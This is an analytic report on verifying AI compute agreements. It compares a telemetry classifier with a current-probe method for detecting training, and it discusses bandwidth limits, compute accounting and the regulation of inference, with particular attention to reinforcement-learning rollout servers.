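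In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (June 2026), Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier to decide from 30 seconds of readings whether an NVIDIA chip was training a model. They used nine readings that the chips report about themselves, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. Software can collect these once a second without noticeably slowing the job. The researchers recorded 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 runs of other work, such as physics simulations and video processing.

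In September, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 GPU (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). Their classifier sorted five-second recordings of the current into training, inference and non-AI work. In an inspection, the inspector would own the probe, so the operator could not alter its readings with software.

| | June telemetry study | September current-probe study |
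|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Nine readings, once a second | Current, 10 million times a second |
| Hardware | Nine GPU models, up to eight GPUs in one machine | One H200 |
| Data | 1,404 runs, 421 of them disguised training | 930 ordinary recordings and 680 of disguised training |
| Main accuracy | 98.2% | 97%, on models absent from the classifier's training data |
| Detection of unfamiliar kinds of disguised training | 43–100%, depending on the kind | At least 99% for three kinds, 48–88% for the fourth |
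| Reinforcement learning pipeline tested | No | No |

The June study's average accuracy on unfamiliar disguises was 95.2%, or 92.2% including those designed with knowledge of the classifier. Gargiulo and Kulp mistakenly give this average as 98.2%. An extra rule raised their own result for the hardest kind of disguise to at least 98%.

These are good results for the tasks the researchers chose, but neither study included a trainer exchanging weights and rollouts with an inference engine. Rahman and Tajdari ran many language models, but they list serving many users at once as a gap. In the September study, "inference" meant processing inputs of 512 tokens without generating text. A rollout server spends most of its time generating text, so it is unknown how well that classifier would recognize one.

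Better data would not solve the main problem. A rollout server computes no gradients and runs no optimizer, so a perfect classifier would correctly label it as inference. In the first SemiAnalysis run, the classifier would label 64 chips as training and 192 as inference, but it could not show that they belonged to the same run.

These servers don't run the optimizer step, which Gargiulo and Kulp found to be the clearest sign of training. The step probably stands out because the chip draws less current while it waits for memory. The measurements would work better for colocated reinforcement learning, where the same chips generate and train, but an inspector would have to watch for long enough to see the chip train, because a five-second recording might contain only generation.

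A different classifier might look for the bursts of incoming data that accompany weight updates. Neither study tried this, and a server that switches between ordinary models would probably produce similar bursts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, suggests briefly letting inspectors see the code, recording how the chips behave during an approved job, and later checking that their behaviour still matches the recording. But a model generating rollouts might also match a recording of the same model answering customers.

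False alarms would be a concern even when detecting trainers. The June classifier detected 98.9% of training but wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. If an inspector checked 100 training chips and 1,000 others once each, the classifier would flag about 99 training chips and 31 others, so almost a quarter of its alarms would be false. Repeated checks could help, unless the classifier misclassified the same workload every time. Inspectors can also require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but they would then miss more training.

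Telemetry is relatively private because it contains no weights, prompts or code. Physical probes need access to the building, and Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which side channels revealed the structure of models and even users' text. They propose the probe as an additional safeguard because an operator might falsify telemetry. Rahman and Tajdari also recommend combining several kinds of measurement and using hardware that protects the readings.

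In April 2026, Ansari rated workload classification as ready for cooperative cloud companies, but not yet for operators who try to avoid detection. The two later studies provide some of the missing evidence. They help an inspector find the trainer, but the inspector would still need another way to identify its rollout servers.

### Limiting bandwidth

Inspectors could also restrict how fast groups of chips exchange data. In conventional large-scale training, many groups work on copies of the same model and regularly combine their gradients. A group that responds to users needs to exchange little more than text with the outside world.

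Scher and Thiergart illustrate the difference with Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, running on groups of 128 H100s. One set of gradients takes up about 810 GB at two bytes each. If each group sends a set every 6.2 seconds, it needs 131 GB per second of bandwidth in each direction. For inference, they estimate that a group reads about 40,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 KB per second, about 1.5 million times less.

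Newer training methods combine gradients less often and compress them. Scher and Thiergart allow for a 100-fold saving from each technique, which lowers the required bandwidth to 13.1 MB per second. They suggest an example limit of 125 KB per second, or 1 megabit per second (Mb/s), which would be enough for text but would make training across groups about 100 times slower.

Rollout servers do not fit this picture, because they send out tokens and receive weights. A limit on outgoing data would affect them no more than a chat service. Only a limit on incoming data could slow the updates, and its effect would depend on how strict it was. The table gives transfer times for a model with a trillion weights:

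| Speed of the connection | Complete set of weights, 2 TB | Update compressed 100-fold, 20 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Mb/s | 185 days | 44 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second (Gb/s) | 4.4 hours | 2.7 minutes |
| 400 Gb/s | 40 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

At 1 Gb/s, conventional training of Llama 3.1 across groups would be impractically slow, because sending one set of gradients would take 1.8 hours instead of a few seconds. A rollout server could receive a complete trillion-weight model every 4.4 hours, which is often enough for Cursor's five-hour cycle. If weight updates could be compressed 100-fold, each update would arrive in less than three minutes, well within Qwen-CUA's seven-minute interval. A bandwidth limit that stopped the exchange of gradients might therefore still allow reinforcement learning.

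The stricter limit of 1 Mb/s would block frequent weight updates, but it would also make ordinary services hard to run, since loading Llama 3.1 would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest allowing fast connections occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. A rollout server that received new weights at that rate would need five and a half years for 1,000 updates, whereas Qwen-CUA completed that many in about five days.

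Some runs would fit inside a single group. One of the SemiAnalysis runs used 32 chips for training and 64 for generation, so if the limit applied to traffic between groups of 128, all 96 chips could still exchange data freely. Generating synthetic data would also escape the limit, because a server can do it for months without receiving new weights. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that bandwidth limits might do little to slow training that consists mostly of inference.

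The limits would help protect privacy, since inspectors would need to examine cables and network equipment but not code. They raise no false alarms in the usual sense, but they can obstruct permitted work. Services that generate images or video might need exemptions because their outputs are much larger than text. Scher and Thiergart think governments could have suitable equipment ready in less than two years. They respond to concerns about new training methods by arguing that gradients are much larger than text and that inspectors could adjust the limit as methods change.

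### Accounting for all the chip time

In compute accounting, inspectors start from the total amount of computing at a facility and ask the operator to explain nearly all of it. They check a sample of the declared work and make sure that the unexplained time is too short for a large undeclared run, so they do not need to recognize every workload from the outside.

Baker and colleagues propose partial re-running as one way to check the sample. For training, inspectors would pick two successive saved versions of a model at random and repeat the training between them. For inference, they would regenerate the answers to randomly chosen prompts. If 5% of the declared answers were false and the inspectors could reproduce every true one exactly, re-running 100 answers would find at least one false answer with probability 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%.

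In ordinary training, inspectors can require the developer to use the data in a verifiably random order, which makes it harder to invent a false training history. This does not work in reinforcement learning when the model writes its own data during the run. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors check how the developer generated the data instead, which here would mean checking the rollouts.

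Accounting could also identify a rollout server this way. To repeat an update, inspectors need the rollouts that the trainer used, and they can ask which machines generated them. If the operator had listed those machines under customer service, the two parts of the declaration would not match. An inspector who only re-ran answers from the server would confirm that it used the declared model, but would not learn that the answers went to a trainer.

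*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) showed that inspectors who know the relevant details of how an engine ran can predict its output to the last bit on four types of NVIDIA GPU, without changing the engine. Exact reproduction had looked difficult because the same model can give slightly different results on different hardware. For a rollout that continued through a weight update, inspectors would also need every version of the weights that contributed to it.

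Keeping these versions is affordable. Baker and colleagues use a price of $90 for a 2 TB drive, so saving all 1,000 versions of a trillion-weight model would cost about $90,000. The security risk is a greater concern, since a thief could steal any saved copy.

Honest reinforcement learning could also trigger false alarms. In one version of accounting, inspectors calculate

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × assumed utilization)

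Suppose 100 rollout chips run for an hour and use 5% of their arithmetic capacity. If the inspectors assume the chips use 50%, the declared work accounts for only 10 of the 100 chip-hours, and the other 90 look suspicious. If they assume 10%, it accounts for 50. If they assume 5%, it accounts for all 100, but if the chips could do the same work faster, the operator could use the spare time for something undeclared.

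Baker and colleagues reply that inspectors can use the efficiency that operators achieve in practice, help operators improve it, and compare the chips' power use with the declared work. Inspectors would need a separate utilization estimate for rollouts, so they would have to know which servers generated the rollouts. If the numbers still did not match, inspectors could ask for an explanation or investigate more closely before considering a penalty.

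Re-running inference also requires storing prompts, which may contain medical or government secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping prompts for only a few days, letting customers store their own data, or exempting small customers. They estimate that storage would add about 0.01% to the cost of inference. Rollouts that answer the developer's own test questions raise fewer privacy concerns than ordinary services, although those questions may be trade secrets.

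Accounting is not ready for use between rival governments, which would need computing facilities that both sides trust, reliable sensors and better estimates of how efficiently chips can run. Baker and colleagues argue that research and pilot projects could solve these problems, and that whistleblowers and interviews could provide some assurance in the meantime. A company checking its own records could start sooner, because it already has access to its weights, prompts and machines.

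### Regulating inference too

If rollout servers are hard to tell from ordinary ones, regulators could cover both, so that the distinction matters less. The definition of large-scale computing that Baker and colleagues use already includes deploying finished models. By that definition, the rollout servers in the *Beam Model Technical Report* would be covered whatever their purpose. Their 234,000 GPU-days are equivalent to 2,600 chips running for 90 days.

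*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that a model can become more capable after training if it generates more attempts, reasons for longer or works with tools. In the paper's example, extra inference lets a model trained with 10^24 operations reach a level that would otherwise need 10^26. A rule that applied only to training would not account for such gains, which is another reason to regulate inference.

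Ansari lists 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference and finds that 15 of them rely on technology already in commercial use. The ratings cover only the underlying technology, not whether a complete regulatory system is ready. None of the 20 was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the models itself. A second rater checked seven of the ratings and agreed exactly on five.

Ansari also says that the EU AI Act's compute threshold does not cover inference. This is true of inference that serves customers with a finished model, but not of all inference during development, since the European Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate private synthetic data towards the threshold.

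Counting all inference toward a training threshold would work badly. A popular service could pass the threshold because many people used it, even if the model never became more capable. A model with 37 billion active weights, for example, would use 10^25 operations after processing about 135 trillion tokens. Regulators would do better to set separate duties for inference, based on criteria such as the number of chips or the model's abilities.

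Monitoring individual requests could greatly reduce privacy, because it reveals much more about ordinary people than monitoring a training run does. Checking customers' identities is also harder when a service handles a constant stream of small, automated requests than when a few companies rent large clusters for months. Ansari acknowledges these problems but argues that training thresholds cannot govern what happens after a model is finished, so they should serve only as a first filter. Limiting the rules to very large operations, as Baker and colleagues do, would spare most small users.

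Extending a rule to inference removes the need to identify rollout servers only if the rule imposes the same duty on training and inference. A requirement to secure model weights or report large clusters could do this. Under a treaty that banned large training runs but allowed people to keep using existing models, inspectors would still have to find out where a server's answers went.
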